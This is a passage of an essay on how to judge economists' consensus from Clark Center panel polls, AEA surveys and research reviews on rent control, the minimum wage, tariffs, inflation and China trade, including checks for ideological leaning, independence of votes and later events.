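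The next table applies the test to five statements from Clark Center polls. Two come from a survey of the center's Finance panel on executive pay, two from a poll on taxing New York City second homes worth $5 million or more, and one from the 2024 rent-cap poll.

| Statement, shortened | Word of approval | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring a non-binding shareholder vote on executive pay was a good idea | "good idea" | Not stated | Not stated | Value judgement |
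| The typical chief executive is paid more than his or her marginal contribution to the firm's value | None | Pay minus contribution | The same firm without that contribution | Claim about effects |
| The second-home tax would raise at least $500 million a year | None | Revenue | No such tax | Claim about effects |
| The second-home tax would make housing substantially more affordable for ordinary New Yorkers | None | Affordability for a loosely defined group | No such tax | Claim about effects, once someone defines the group |
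| A 5% rent cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off | "better off" | Net gain of a mixed group | No cap | Mixed |

The statement about chief executives shows why searching for loaded words isn't enough. It compares two quantities, even though it sounds like a complaint about greed. Someone who thinks executives deserve all their pay could still agree with it, because whether high pay is unfair is a separate question.

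The statement about the rent cap is the hardest to sort. Some middle-income Americans would keep a cheap apartment, and others would fail to find one. Richard Schmalensee of MIT summed up his answer as "Some yes, many no." Eric Maskin of Harvard also expected gains for some and losses for others. To vote, a panelist who expects both has to add up the gains and losses, and most economists probably do so in dollars. An assistant can use the vote as evidence that the panel expected no large net gain for the group, but it shouldn't tell a middle-income tenant that the cap wouldn't help her.

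The assistant should apply the cut-off only to claims that pass this test. If 95% of a panel called a policy a good idea, the assistant could report that the panel overwhelmingly favoured it, but should not treat the policy's merit as settled. The same applies to the 2013 statement that a $9 minimum wage would be "a desirable policy", and to summaries of research. The encyclopedia article *Rent control* quotes a 2009 literature review by Blair Jenkins, who found a "rare consensus" that rent control "creates many more problems than it solves". Counting the problems requires first deciding whether a tenant who never moves is a problem or a success.

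### Economists' policy judgements as expertise

Some economists would object that this test discards their most useful knowledge. Kholodilin (2024) argues in *Rent Control* that governments should decide on rent control through a comprehensive cost-benefit analysis, and that the policy is sensible only if its net benefit is positive. On this view, judging a policy as a whole is part of an economist's job. Economists are trained to notice costs that fall on people absent from the debate, such as a nurse who can't find an apartment in the city because nobody moves out. A user who asks whether rent control is a good idea wants an overall answer, and a list of effects leaves them to do the weighing, which is the hardest part and one they are less prepared to do than an economist.

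Most people are bad at tracing indirect effects, and an economist's opposition to a policy is often evidence about effects that no poll has covered. Sometimes the effects nearly decide whether a policy is worth supporting. If a policy fails by its supporters' own standards, one can call it counterproductive without adding a value of one's own. If rent control in San Francisco had reduced rental supply without benefiting covered tenants, few supporters would have had much reason to defend it.

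But the San Francisco law did help covered tenants to stay, and a cost-benefit analysis has to put a monetary value on that. The usual method is to ask what people would pay for a benefit, which gives more weight to those who can pay more. Mason says society has a legitimate interest in recognising that someone who has lived in an apartment for 15 years has a right to remain. If he is right, the tenant's claim doesn't disappear when a richer household offers more for the apartment. Economists can estimate what it would cost to honour such a right, but they can't determine from their training whether it exists.

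An assistant should report economists' policy judgements when it has them, and attribute them. "Most of these economists opposed the policy, mainly because they expected it to reduce supply" gives the user both the judgement and the reason for it. "Rent control is bad policy" hides the fact that the judgement depends on how someone weighs the policy's effects. The assistant usually can't make even the first statement about rent control, because the centre's polls recorded votes on effects and only a few comments that condemned the policy outright. In one, Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth called the 5% cap an "embarrassingly bad proposal".

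### Whether effects can be separated from values at all

An opposite objection is that claims about effects also depend on values. Economists often judge housing policy by efficiency, roughly whether each apartment goes to the household that would pay most for it, and treating that as the goal is a value judgement. Choosing which outcomes to ask about also involves values. The centre asked the panel about supply, investment and inequality rather than evictions or how long children stay at one school. Votes on supply can look neutral and still make a policy seem worse than it would if the centre had also asked about security.

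The words used to describe an effect can also imply a judgement about it. Diamond and colleagues found that covered tenants moved less, by 3.5 percentage points, and note that one could view this as a harm or a success. Saying that rent control "locks tenants into their apartments" implies that it stops them from moving when they marry or have a child, while saying that it "prevents displacement" implies that it lets them stay in a city they would otherwise have had to leave.

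Values influence which questions people ask much more than the answers. A tenant organiser and a landlord may disagree about whether conversions matter, but if they both count the converted buildings, they should get the same number. Researchers can usually replace loaded words with something countable. "Displacement" becomes the share of tenants who left the city, and "misallocation" might become the number of single people in three-bedroom apartments. These measures lose some of the original meaning, and people will argue about which is best, but they can check the results whatever their views on rent control.

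This reply doesn't settle which outcomes to consider, and no wording test can. An assistant can reduce the problem by covering the outcomes that matter to each side, even when the survey asked about only one of them. For rent control, that means reporting how long covered tenants stay as well as what happens to rental supply. The assistant can cite panel votes on supply and investment, but it has to rely on studies such as the San Francisco one for how long tenants stay, and it should tell the user that the panel hasn't voted on that outcome.

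## Whether agreement reflects evidence or a shared outlook

In 2012, the panel overwhelmingly rejected the claim that limits on rent increases had been good for affordable rental housing. Its members may have reached the same conclusion from the research, or they may have voted alike because economists tend to distrust price controls. Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the panelists relied on evidence and judged somewhat independently of each other.

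A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose each of 40 economists has a 60% chance of being right about a claim, the claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and the vote is 30 to 10 in favour. If the economists judge independently, the odds that the claim is true are

(0.6 / 0.4)^(30 − 10) ≈ 3,300 to 1.

Now suppose they form four groups of ten, and everyone in a group votes the same way. The vote is still 30 to 10, but it contains only four separate judgements, three for and one against. The odds fall to

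(0.6 / 0.4)^(3 − 1) = 2.25 to 1,

which is a probability of about 69%. Economists who read the same studies also vote alike. This is harmless if the studies are good, although 40 votes that all rest on one study can't be better evidence than the study itself.

### Looking for opposing camps

Gordon and Dahl used the panel's first 80 questions to test two views of the profession. In one, economists follow the evidence, so they agree where there is plenty of it and share doubts where there isn't. In the other, a market-friendly camp and an interventionist camp interpret the same evidence differently.

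Gordon and Dahl found that only 6% of responses opposed the consensus, and 32 of the 80 questions drew no opposing votes. But they defined consensus generously. In one poll, 54% of panelists disagreed that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least one percentage point in 2012, and 41% were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl counted this as consensus because nobody agreed, while the strict rule for settled claims would class it as contested. When they counted every response other than the most common answer as dissent, the share of dissenting responses rose from 6% to 30%.

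Gordon and Dahl then looked for camps among the panelists in several ways. Panelists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, were no more likely to agree with each other than other pairs. Two panelists who had worked in Washington for opposing parties were no more likely to disagree. A statistical search for clusters found only three or four individuals with unusual views. Gordon and Dahl also took the questions most likely to divide economists politically and marked the answer that a believer in free markets would give. If there were camps, some panelists would have consistently given that answer and others consistently rejected it. The differences between panelists were no larger than chance would often produce (p = 0.70).

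Their other main result is that on questions with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain responses was 25 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the share opposing the consensus was 8 points lower. This is what one would expect if economists base their answers on evidence. The most divisive question was whether fracking for natural gas would significantly stimulate US exports, a subject with little research at the time and no obvious party line.

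This is encouraging, but Gordon and Dahl decided themselves which literatures were large, and they describe this as a judgement call. A large literature also doesn't guarantee agreement. Economists have studied the minimum wage for decades, but the panel still divided almost evenly over its effect on jobs in a survey taken four months after Gordon and Dahl's data end.

### A spectrum without camps

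In *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, the sociologists Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) later reached a different conclusion from a longer run of the same polls, covering 47 panelists and nearly 200 questions. They asked whether an economist's vote on one question helps predict that economist's votes on others.

Their method, principal components analysis, gives each economist a score:

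s(i) = Σ w(q) × [x(i, q) − x̄(q)].

Here x(i, q) is economist i's answer to question q, coded as 1 for "agree", 1.5 for "strongly agree", -1 for "disagree", -1.5 for "strongly disagree", and 0 for "uncertain" or "no opinion". The average answer to the question is x̄(q). Using no information about politics, a computer chooses the weights w(q) to spread the economists' scores as widely as possible while holding the sum of the squared weights fixed. A question gets a large weight if the answers to it correlate with the answers to many others.

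The resulting scores nevertheless had a clear political meaning. Economists at one end favoured the bank and car industry bailouts, the 2009 stimulus and a higher minimum wage, while those at the other supported school vouchers and opposed laws against price gouging. This one dimension accounted for a modest 10–12% of the variation in votes, but Van Gunten and colleagues never got a dimension that strong when they randomly shuffled the votes on each question 1,000 times. For the 31 economists who voted in both the earlier and later years, scores from the two periods had a correlation of 0.85.

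The scores also matched facts from outside the survey. Many panelists were in the middle, but almost everyone well towards the market end worked at Chicago, Stanford or Yale, had a right-leaning affiliation, or both. Almost everyone well towards the interventionist end worked at Harvard, MIT, Princeton or Berkeley, had a left-leaning affiliation, or both.

Panelists who shared more coauthors had closer scores. Economists may choose coauthors who already think as they do, or they may come to agree by working together, and the data can't separate the two. In either case, two votes from the same circle of coauthors probably contain less information than two votes from different circles.

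### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of questions is part of the explanation. Van Gunten and colleagues list the ten questions that counted most in the earlier years. The centre asked five of these, including those on the minimum wage and the bailouts, after the period covered by Gordon and Dahl's data. The panel also votes on many textbook points, such as whether people can predict the stock market. Bet On It objects that the questions are often very uncontroversial, and Van Gunten and colleagues call some of them "softball" items. On 30% of the questions they studied, nobody opposed the most common view.

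This criticism weakens any claim about how much economists agree in general. It matters less for classifying a single claim, because adding easy questions to the survey doesn't change the vote on rent control.

The researchers also meant different things by a divide. Gordon and Dahl looked for separate groups, while Van Gunten and colleagues looked for a spectrum. They can both be right, because economists can differ in consistent ways without forming separate groups. Similarly, a search for clusters won't split a town's adults into tall and short groups, since most people are in between, but a person's height still helps to predict their shoe size.

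The choice of statistics can affect the result even when the questions are the same. Jelveh and colleagues estimated economists' politics from the wording of their academic articles and found that the estimates were correlated with the panel votes in Gordon and Dahl's own data. *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data* (Van Gunten, 2023) found a similar alignment in representative surveys of economists, despite moderately high agreement on the issues.

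The panel seems to have political leanings, which show mainly on questions about government intervention, but no opposing camps. Economists with such leanings can still be judging honestly. An economist may favour intervention because she has studied markets that fail, and Van Gunten and colleagues point out that such positions can rest on evidence.

### Confidence on politically charged questions

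The same leanings affect how sure economists say they are. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, studied 8,425 responses by 49 panelists to 241 questions. They used each economist's distance from the middle of the spectrum, in either direction, as a measure of ideological strength (S), and each question's weight as a measure of how politically charged it was (Q). Their model was roughly

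confidence = a + b₁S + b₂Q + b₃(S × Q) + other factors,

where the other factors included expertise and how much the panel disagreed. The estimate of b₃ was clearly positive, while b₁ was not distinguishable from zero. So strongly ideological economists weren't more confident in general, but they were on charged questions. On the most charged fifth of questions, the most ideological fifth of economists reported confidence 1.2 points higher than the least ideological fifth. Expertise in the subject was associated with a smaller increase, of about 0.9 points.

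On school vouchers, one economist strongly agreed and another disagreed, both with a confidence of 10.

As one would hope, the panelists also reported less confidence when the panel disagreed or the subject was outside their field. The study can't show that the ideological economists were wrong more often, because Kozlowski and Van Gunten compared confidence with agreement among colleagues rather than with later events. An economist with firm views may have thought harder about the minimum wage than others in the same field.

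The result still weakens the case for confidence weighting. If a typical economist reports a confidence of 5.9, the average in these data, and a more ideological colleague reports 7.1, the colleague's vote counts for 20% more. Weighting was supposed to give more influence to economists who know more, but on charged questions it also gives more to those who are more ideological. They are also less likely to choose "uncertain" on these questions. A panel with more of them could therefore look divided where another would look unsure, even if both had read the same research.

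### Whether a famous name changes the answer

Economists may also agree with a claim because of who made it. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested this on 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Each rated the same 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some saw a statement with a mainstream author's name, others saw it with the name of someone further from the mainstream, and a separate group saw no names.

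The average rating was about 3.6 with a mainstream name. A less mainstream name lowered it by 0.26 points, roughly the effect of one in four economists lowering their rating by one point. Removing the names lowered it by about 0.41 points. Yet 82% of participants said that one should reject an argument only on its substance.

The names could have influenced economists without political bias, because the statements were complex and hard to verify, and readers who can't check a claim can reasonably give some weight to its author's record. Javdani and Chang reply that an author's real credibility shouldn't depend on the reader's politics, but the effect of the less mainstream names was about 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and 0.36 among those on the far right. The less mainstream authors were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones, so this difference looks like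 political bias.

The reply isn't conclusive, since economists with different views of how markets work may sincerely disagree about which scholars are reliable. Javdani and Chang also told the group that saw no names that they had withheld the sources so that people would judge the content alone. This may have made that group more critical, which would weaken the comparison with it.

The experiment is good evidence that the name attached to a statement influences how economists, including specialists, judge it. In the earlier version, *Who Said or What Said?* (2019), Javdani and Chang report that the effect was similar for people inside and outside the relevant field. But the experiment doesn't measure bias in the Clark Center votes, where the statements have no author attached and are much plainer. Javdani and Chang chose complex statements partly because ideology can have more influence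 on how people judge them.

Reputation could still affect the votes indirectly. Panelists know who wrote the leading studies and may trust a famous author's result more than an equally good one from an unknown researcher. Panelists are also famous, and if other economists defer to them, a later survey that agrees with the panel is not wholly independent confirmation.

### Assumptions that every economist shares

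Differences in political leanings create a pattern in the votes, but an assumption that every panelist holds does not, because it pushes them all the same way. Searching for camps or a spectrum therefore cannot detect it. All the panelists trained in economics, and most learned the same basic models of supply and demand. Van Gunten and colleagues found no sign that where panelists earned their doctorates affected their position on the spectrum, but this finding compares economics programmes only with one another.

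The economist Bryan Caplan offers some evidence against the suspicion that economists agree because of their politics. In *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, he cites the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which the experts' consensus remains after controlling for party and ideology. In *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide*, he adds that economists' disagreements in that survey look "surprisingly random", although ideology is the most important of the factors that do matter.

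This makes it unlikely that shared politics explains the agreement. It doesn't rule out shared professional habits, such as judging policies by total gains or expecting people to respond strongly to prices, since economists of every party learn them.

The best protection against a suspect shared assumption is evidence that doesn't depend on it. Diamond and colleagues counted actual conversions in San Francisco, which a researcher who doubted economists' models could also have done. Their study therefore supports the claim that rent control reduces rental supply without assuming, as the models do, that landlords respond to lower returns. Whoever classifies a claim can ask what every panelist might be taking for granted, and then look for a study that would have come out differently if that assumption were false.

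### When the public disagrees with economists

In 2013, Paola Sapienza of Northwestern's Kellogg School and Luigi Zingales of Chicago Booth, himself a panelist, compared economists' views with those of the general public. The Clark Center featured their research together with Gordon and Dahl's. If the public rejects a claim that economists accept, it might seem that an assistant should call the claim contested.

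A gap of this kind can have several causes. Suppose 80% of a panel accepts that a tariff makes the country worse off, but only 40% of the public does. Some people may not have seen the research. Others may be thinking of their own town, where the tariff keeps a steel mill open. Some may accept the loss because they care more about the steelworkers than about the price of cars. Others may doubt an assumption behind the economists' answer, such as that workers who lose their jobs to imports will find new jobs that pay as well.

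None of these reasons shows that economists are divided, so the claim about effects should keep its label, but the reasons do affect what a helpful answer contains. For the person thinking of her town, the assistant can explain that a town can gain even when the country as a whole loses. For the person who doubts that laid-off workers find good jobs, it can name the assumption and describe the evidence on it. If the disagreement is about how much steelworkers should count, it is a matter of values, and the assistant should present more than one view.

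Public disagreement shouldn't be enough to make a claim contested, because an industry that wanted a tariff could then change the assistant's answer by paying for advertisements. One could still object to an assistant used by millions of people siding with professors against the majority, since economists have been wrong before and people who live with a policy may notice effects that no study has measured. The assistant can take that local knowledge seriously by looking for research on the effects people describe, and by reporting it even if the panel never voted on it.

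An AI assistant can also be open about economists' leanings. In *Economics is more ideological than economists think* (2016), Van Gunten argues that economists who insist they are impartial should ask whether doing so is the best way to regain the public's trust. An assistant that presents every panel vote as free of politics would invite the same distrust.

### Checks before calling a claim settled

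Before an assistant states a claim as settled, whoever classifies it can ask three questions about the vote:

1. Do the votes follow the panelists' known leanings?
2. Do the comments cite research?
3. Do specialists vote differently from everyone else?

The strict rule from the minimum wage section can miss political leanings because the panel isn't politically balanced. Van Gunten and colleagues counted only five panelists with right-leaning affiliations among the 47 they studied, while ten had held posts in Democratic administrations. The rule allows up to 10% of votes against a settled claim, or four out of 40, so a claim could count as settled even if four of those five panelists rejected it and the fifth was uncertain.

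Past votes are a better guide to leanings than affiliations, which most panelists lack. The classifier can score each panelist on the market–intervention spectrum, leaving out the vote under examination so that it doesn't influence the score, and divide the panel into three equal groups. Suppose 39 economists vote:

| Group | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventionist end | 13 | 0 | 0 |
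| Middle | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Market end | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 6 | 3 |

Overall, 77% agree and 8% disagree, which passes the strict rule. But only five of the 13 economists at the market end accept the claim. If the same votes were divided at random, that group would have so few supporters less than once in 1,000 tries, though smaller differences mean little in groups of this size. Because the vote depends heavily on who is on the panel, the assistant should treat the claim as leaning rather than settled. If most economists at both ends accept a claim, political leanings are a poor explanation for the agreement.

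Panelists' comments give some idea of what they relied on. In the minimum wage polls, several discussed what existing estimates could and couldn't show, while Thaler cited no evidence in his remark about the sun and the earth in the rent control poll. Panelists often leave no comment and have little reason to cite studies for a textbook point, so a lack of citations is a reason to look up the research, not to downgrade the claim. When several panelists cite studies, the classifier should check whether they all mean the same one.

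Specialists' votes are especially useful when considered alongside their political leanings. Gordon and Dahl found that panelists with the same expertise tended to agree more than other pairs did. Yet Van Gunten and colleagues found that such pairs were further apart politically, perhaps because the centre deliberately chose people of different leanings within each field. If two labour economists with opposing politics both accept a claim about wages, their agreement is unlikely to be due to politics or ignorance of the research.

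The steel and aluminium vote was unanimous, so it passes the check on leanings without any calculation. The claim that a $15 minimum wage would lower employment in many states needs more care, because statements about the minimum wage in 2013 and 2015 were among those that best separated market-leaning panelists from interventionists. An assistant that reports the 2021 vote on this claim should add that economists' answers on the minimum wage tend to follow their broader views about markets.

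## Checking one survey against other evidence and later events

A panel vote shows only what about 40 professors thought at one moment. An assistant has a much better reason to call a claim settled if someone has also checked that other economists agree, that the research supports the majority, and that the answer is still right years later.

### What a second group of economists thinks

The best available check on the Clark Center's US panel is the survey of AEA members. Both groups have voted on tariffs, rent limits and the minimum wage, but the statements were worded differently, so the table pairs the closest ones. For AEA members, "accepted" includes those who agreed with provisos. The AEA figures for tariffs and the minimum wage come from Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez. Arnott's *Time for Revisionism on Rent Control?* reports the AEA figure for rents, which comes from the 1990 round.

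| Subject | AEA members | Clark Center US panel (statements shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | "Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare": 95% accepted, 2020–21 | New steel and aluminium tariffs will improve Americans' welfare: 0 agreed, 40 disagreed, 2018 |
| Rent limits | "A ceiling on rents reduces the quantity and quality of housing available": 93.5% accepted, 1990 | Limits on rent increases have had a positive impact on affordable rental housing: 1 agreed, 33 disagreed, 2012 |
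| Minimum wage | "A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers": 65% accepted, 2020–21 | $15 would lower low-wage employment in many states: 19 agreed, 14 were uncertain, 6 disagreed, 2021 |

The panel's vote on tariffs covers only two metals, so it doesn't by itself justify telling a user that most economists think tariffs usually make a country worse off. The two surveys together do, because the AEA statement covers tariffs in general, with the word "usually" allowing for exceptions.

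The check on rents is weaker because the members' 93.5% is now 36 years old, and the 2020–21 questionnaire had no proposition about rents. Arnott also remarks that the statement hardly distinguishes between economists with different attitudes to rent control, presumably because someone who favours mild limits could still accept it. *When Economists Agree* (2009), an article from a fact-checking project, still repeated Greg Mankiw's list of propositions that most economists accept, with the rent statement at 93%, apparently the 1990 result. An assistant that picked up "93% of economists" from such lists would be repeating what AEA members thought in 1990.

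The minimum wage is the only subject on which the two groups voted at nearly the same time. AEA members couldn't answer "uncertain", so the fairest comparison leaves out the panel's uncertain votes, which puts agreement at 76% on the panel and 65% among the members. Under the labels from the minimum wage section, the panel's vote is "leaning" and the members' vote is "divided". The wording could explain the gap, since the panel considered a doubling of the federal minimum and the members considered a minimum wage of no stated size. The outcomes also differ, because a worker who loses a job and stops looking for another is no longer counted as unemployed. Under the strict rule, neither claim counts as settled.

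The two groups could agree because they share a political outlook. Of the AEA respondents who gave their ideology, 47% called themselves liberal or very liberal and 11% conservative or very conservative. The panel also had few members with right-leaning affiliations.

### Changes over three decades

The AEA surveys repeat many propositions word for word, so they can show whether a consensus lasts. The table gives the share of respondents who accepted each proposition, with or without provisos.

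| AEA statement | 1990 | 2000 | 2011 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare | 95% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 82% | 73% | 74% | 65% |
| A large trade deficit has an adverse effect on the economy | 67% | 51% | 63% | 35% |

Opinion on tariffs barely moved, although the share who agreed without provisos fell from 78% to 69%. On the minimum wage, that share fell from 63% to 30%.

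In 2011 most respondents thought a large trade deficit harmed the economy, but about nine years later most disagreed. If the user says that tariffs make the country richer by closing the trade deficit, an assistant relying on the 2011 survey would reply that most economists worry about large deficits. Some of the change could come from who answered, since the share of business economists fell from 19.5% to 13% between the two rounds, but that 6.5-point drop is too small to explain the whole 28-point change in the answers.

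The published consensus labels need care too. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez classify the 2020–21 answers on the minimum wage as "moderate" consensus, yet 30% agreed, 35% agreed with provisos and 35% disagreed, which is nearly an even three-way split. A proposition gets the "moderate" label if it passes one of three statistical tests, and the easiest requires only that the answers differ from an even split by more than chance would explain. In a sample this large, all but one of the 46 propositions passed that test. An assistant should therefore use the percentages and apply its own cut-off.

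### Rent control: the votes and the research agree

*Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (Kholodilin, 2024), a peer-reviewed article, reviews studies of rent control from many countries and periods. Kholodilin also summarised the findings for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. The table shows how many studies found that rent control lowered, didn't change or raised each outcome, with the number of published studies in brackets.

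| Outcome | Lower | No effect | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in controlled housing | 56 (37) | 6 (4) | 3 (1) |
| Rents in uncontrolled housing | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 14 (10) |
| Housing supply | 12 (9) | 3 (1) | 1 (0) |
| New construction | 11 (10) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) |
| Housing quality | 15 (11) | 5 (2) | 0 (0) |
| Residents' mobility | 25 (20) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |

The supply row matches the panel's 2024 vote on the 5% cap, which leaned towards a substantial fall in the number of apartments for rent. The research doesn't change that label, but the assistant can also state plainly that most studies of the question have found a fall in supply. The table also covers outcomes the panel hasn't voted on. Rent control usually lowered rents for the tenants it covered, which a user who hears only about supply would miss.

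The panel's votes fit the research less closely on construction. The panel agreed overwhelmingly that a four-year rent freeze in New York would substantially deter private housing investment, but five of the 16 studies of construction found no reduction. Two panelists' comments on the Clark Center poll may help explain the mixed evidence. Judith Chevalier of Yale was uncertain because rent stabilization covers new buildings only if they have certain subsidies or agreements. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley agreed because he thought investors would fear that the city might extend the controls. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger probably depends on how much investors trust a city's promise to exempt new buildings. The vote passes the strict rule, but an assistant should present the claim as a forecast about New York and add that studies elsewhere have not always found less building.

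Counting studies gives weak and strong ones equal weight, and a study that found "no effect" may have been too small to detect one. Counts also leave out the size of effects. *A visual essay in housing economics* reports that, on average across 112 published studies, rent control lowered rents by 9.4% in controlled apartments and raised them by 4.8% in uncontrolled ones nearby.

A review's findings also depend on which studies it includes. Kholodilin covers work from 1967 to 2024, including studies of strict wartime controls. The D.C. Policy Center reviews only recent US research on milder laws that allow annual rent increases, so its review is more relevant to most American users. It reports that these laws mainly affect the controlled buildings, many of which owners convert to condominiums.

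### The minimum wage: the votes and the research diverge

*Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021) argues that economists often misjudge what their own literature shows about the minimum wage. One of its examples is the panel's 2015 vote, in which the answers centred on "uncertain".

A review of 70 US minimum wage papers published since 1992 asked each paper's researchers which estimate best captured their conclusion. When they didn't reply, the reviewers chose one themselves. Of the estimates, 79.2% were negative, meaning that a higher minimum wage was associated with lower employment. About 54% were negative and statistically significant at the 10% level. The evidence of negative effects was stronger for teenagers, young adults and less educated workers, and less one-sided in studies of low-wage industries.

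The AEA statement is a better comparison than the 2015 vote, because it names young and unskilled workers and does not specify an amount. The 2015 panel voted on whether the employment rate would be "substantially" lower after a very large increase, and Neumark and Shirley acknowledge that this wording is ambiguous. Opinion and the count of studies do diverge on the AEA statement. The share of members who accepted that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell for three decades, while most of the estimates that Neumark and Shirley collected from the same period were negative.

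One explanation is that members have been misled about the research, and another is that they gave more weight to newer studies. In *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours higher minimum wages, Ben Zipperer describes a 2024 review he wrote with Arindrajit Dube. He says that methods have improved and that the typical result has moved close to zero since 2010. Neumark and Shirley chose not to judge which studies are more reliable, so a weak paper from the 1990s counts as much in their total as a strong one from 2019.

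Zipperer also objects that earlier reviews ignored how much a minimum wage raised pay. Suppose a 10% higher minimum raises a group's average wage by 2% and reduces its employment by 0.4%. The elasticity relative to the minimum wage is −0.4 / 10 = −0.04. Relative to the group's own wage, it is −0.4 / 2 = −0.2, which is five times as large and better reflects what workers gain and lose. Dube and Zipperer convert every study to this second measure. On that measure, the median for studies published since 2010 is −0.04, so a policy that raised a group's average wage by 10% would reduce its employment by 0.4%.

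Both reviews can be right about the numbers, because an elasticity of −0.04 is negative, and so would count towards Neumark and Shirley's 79.2%, but is also close to zero. Much of the dispute is over what counts as small. Zipperer reports that 90% of the studies of broad groups of low-wage workers found no job losses or only small ones, but "small" includes anything up to an elasticity of −0.4. At that limit, if wages rose by 10%, 4% of the group would lose their jobs, while the group's total earnings would still rise by about 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). Workers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a small loss, depending on whether they kept their jobs.

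Research should outweigh a survey vote on what past minimum wage increases did, because economists had little else to base their votes on. But that requires reviews that agree, and these two differ on how to summarise the evidence. Nor are the reviewers neutral. Neumark or Shirley wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 70 papers, and Zipperer had told Congress in 2019 that past increases had done little or no harm. A developer who marked the claim settled based on one review would be deciding the answer by choosing the review, and a survey was meant to avoid that kind of private judgement. The claim should therefore stay contested, and the assistant can report that most estimates are negative and many are small.

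For a $15 federal minimum wage, the panel's doubts should count for more than either review, because adding more studies of small increases doesn't answer the objection that such studies reveal little about such a large one.

### Inflation in 2021

In June 2021 the Clark Center asked its US panel whether the "current combination" of US fiscal and monetary policy posed "a serious risk of prolonged higher inflation". Inflation had been above the Federal Reserve's 2% target since March. That September, Labonte and Weinstock (2021) reported in *Inflation in the Wake of COVID-19* that the Fed and other forecasters expected inflation to return to about 2% in 2022, although critics found this too optimistic. Consumer price inflation instead peaked at about 9% in mid-2022. In February 2026, fewer than 10% of the members NABE surveyed expected inflation to reach the Fed's target that year.

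The inflation that followed doesn't show that panelists who agreed in 2021 were right and those who disagreed were wrong, because the panel's statement was about a risk. We can be certain that the forecast of 2% in 2022 was wrong, because it named a number and a year. An economist who put the chance of prolonged inflation at 25% could call that risk serious, and would have been just as justified if inflation had fallen. Another could have given the same 25% and disagreed because she took "serious" to mean more likely than not.

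The word "current" also makes the votes hard to check against later events. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley wondered why inflation would last if the policy included higher interest rates once inflation appeared. Another panelist thought prolonged inflation "would require a very inattentive Fed". The Fed started raising rates in March 2022, so the combination of policies the panel was judging did not last. Economists still disagree about how much of the inflation came from policy and how much from supply disruptions and energy prices. The outcome is some evidence against anyone who was confident that the risk was low, but it doesn't show which individual votes were right.

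The Clark Center put the same statement to its European panel. Franklin Allen of Imperial College London thought inflation could be either prolonged or temporary. An assistant answering a question about inflation in 2021 would have helped its user more by reporting this uncertainty than by quoting only the official forecast.

### Trade with China

The panel's early trade votes look different after the work of David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on Chinese imports. From 2013 onwards, they showed that parts of the United States whose industries competed with those imports lost manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment than other areas. They later reported that wages and employment in these places stayed low for at least a decade. Many economists had expected workers to find jobs in other industries or regions much sooner.

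These findings are consistent with the panel's 2012 vote that trade with China makes most Americans better off, because a claim about most Americans can be true whatever happens to the rest. Suppose trade gives 95 people $300 a year each and costs five people $4,000 each. Most people are better off, and the total gain of $28,500 exceeds the total loss of $20,000, but the five have lost a large part of their income.

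The findings are a bigger problem for the panel's other 2012 statement, that in the long run the gains from freer trade are much larger than any effects on employment. Nobody can show that this is false without first defining the long run. But if workers take more than a decade to recover, someone who loses a job at 50 may never do so. The panel may well have been right, but an assistant that used its vote to reassure such a worker would have given a bad answer.

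The finding that imports badly harmed some towns doesn't show that tariffs would help them recover. An essay from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2020) argues that technology, companies' market power and changes in tax and regulation explain most of American workers' poor outcomes, and that the recent trade wars hurt the workers they were supposed to help.

Before calling an old vote wrong, a reviewer should check whether the statement covered the outcome that occurred, whether its conditions held, and whether the policy caused the outcome. If people drew a broader claim from the statement than it supports, the vote can stand, and the broader claim needs its own classification.

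### When the panel returns to a question

Repeating a vote on the same statement is a more direct test of whether opinion has changed. Apart from the revotes on 16 early statements, the panel's polls on the minimum wage, tariffs and rent control usually used new wording when they returned to the subject. The Clark Center's 2022 restriction on words that describe the size of an effect makes it harder to repeat a statement exactly. The centre would now have to reword the 2013 statement that a $9 minimum wage would make jobs "noticeably harder" to find.

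The rent control questions are the closest the panel has to a repeated question. By similarly large margins, it rejected the 2012 statement on rent limits and a later one that a New York rent freeze would make affordable housing more available, although the policies differ. In *Economists Are Rethinking Rent Control*, an essay published by an advocacy group, Paul (2025) argues that the profession is changing its mind. That may be true of some economists, but the panel's votes give little sign of it. A new AEA question about rents would be a better test.

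### Votes and forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts with numbers and dates avoid some of the trouble with the inflation vote. If economists state the probability of an event, a developer can later compute the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who in 2021 gave an 80% chance to inflation above 4% in 2022 would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% would score 0.64. Lower is better. Over many forecasts, the average shows whose judgement deserves trust, which no number of "agree" votes on serious risks can do.

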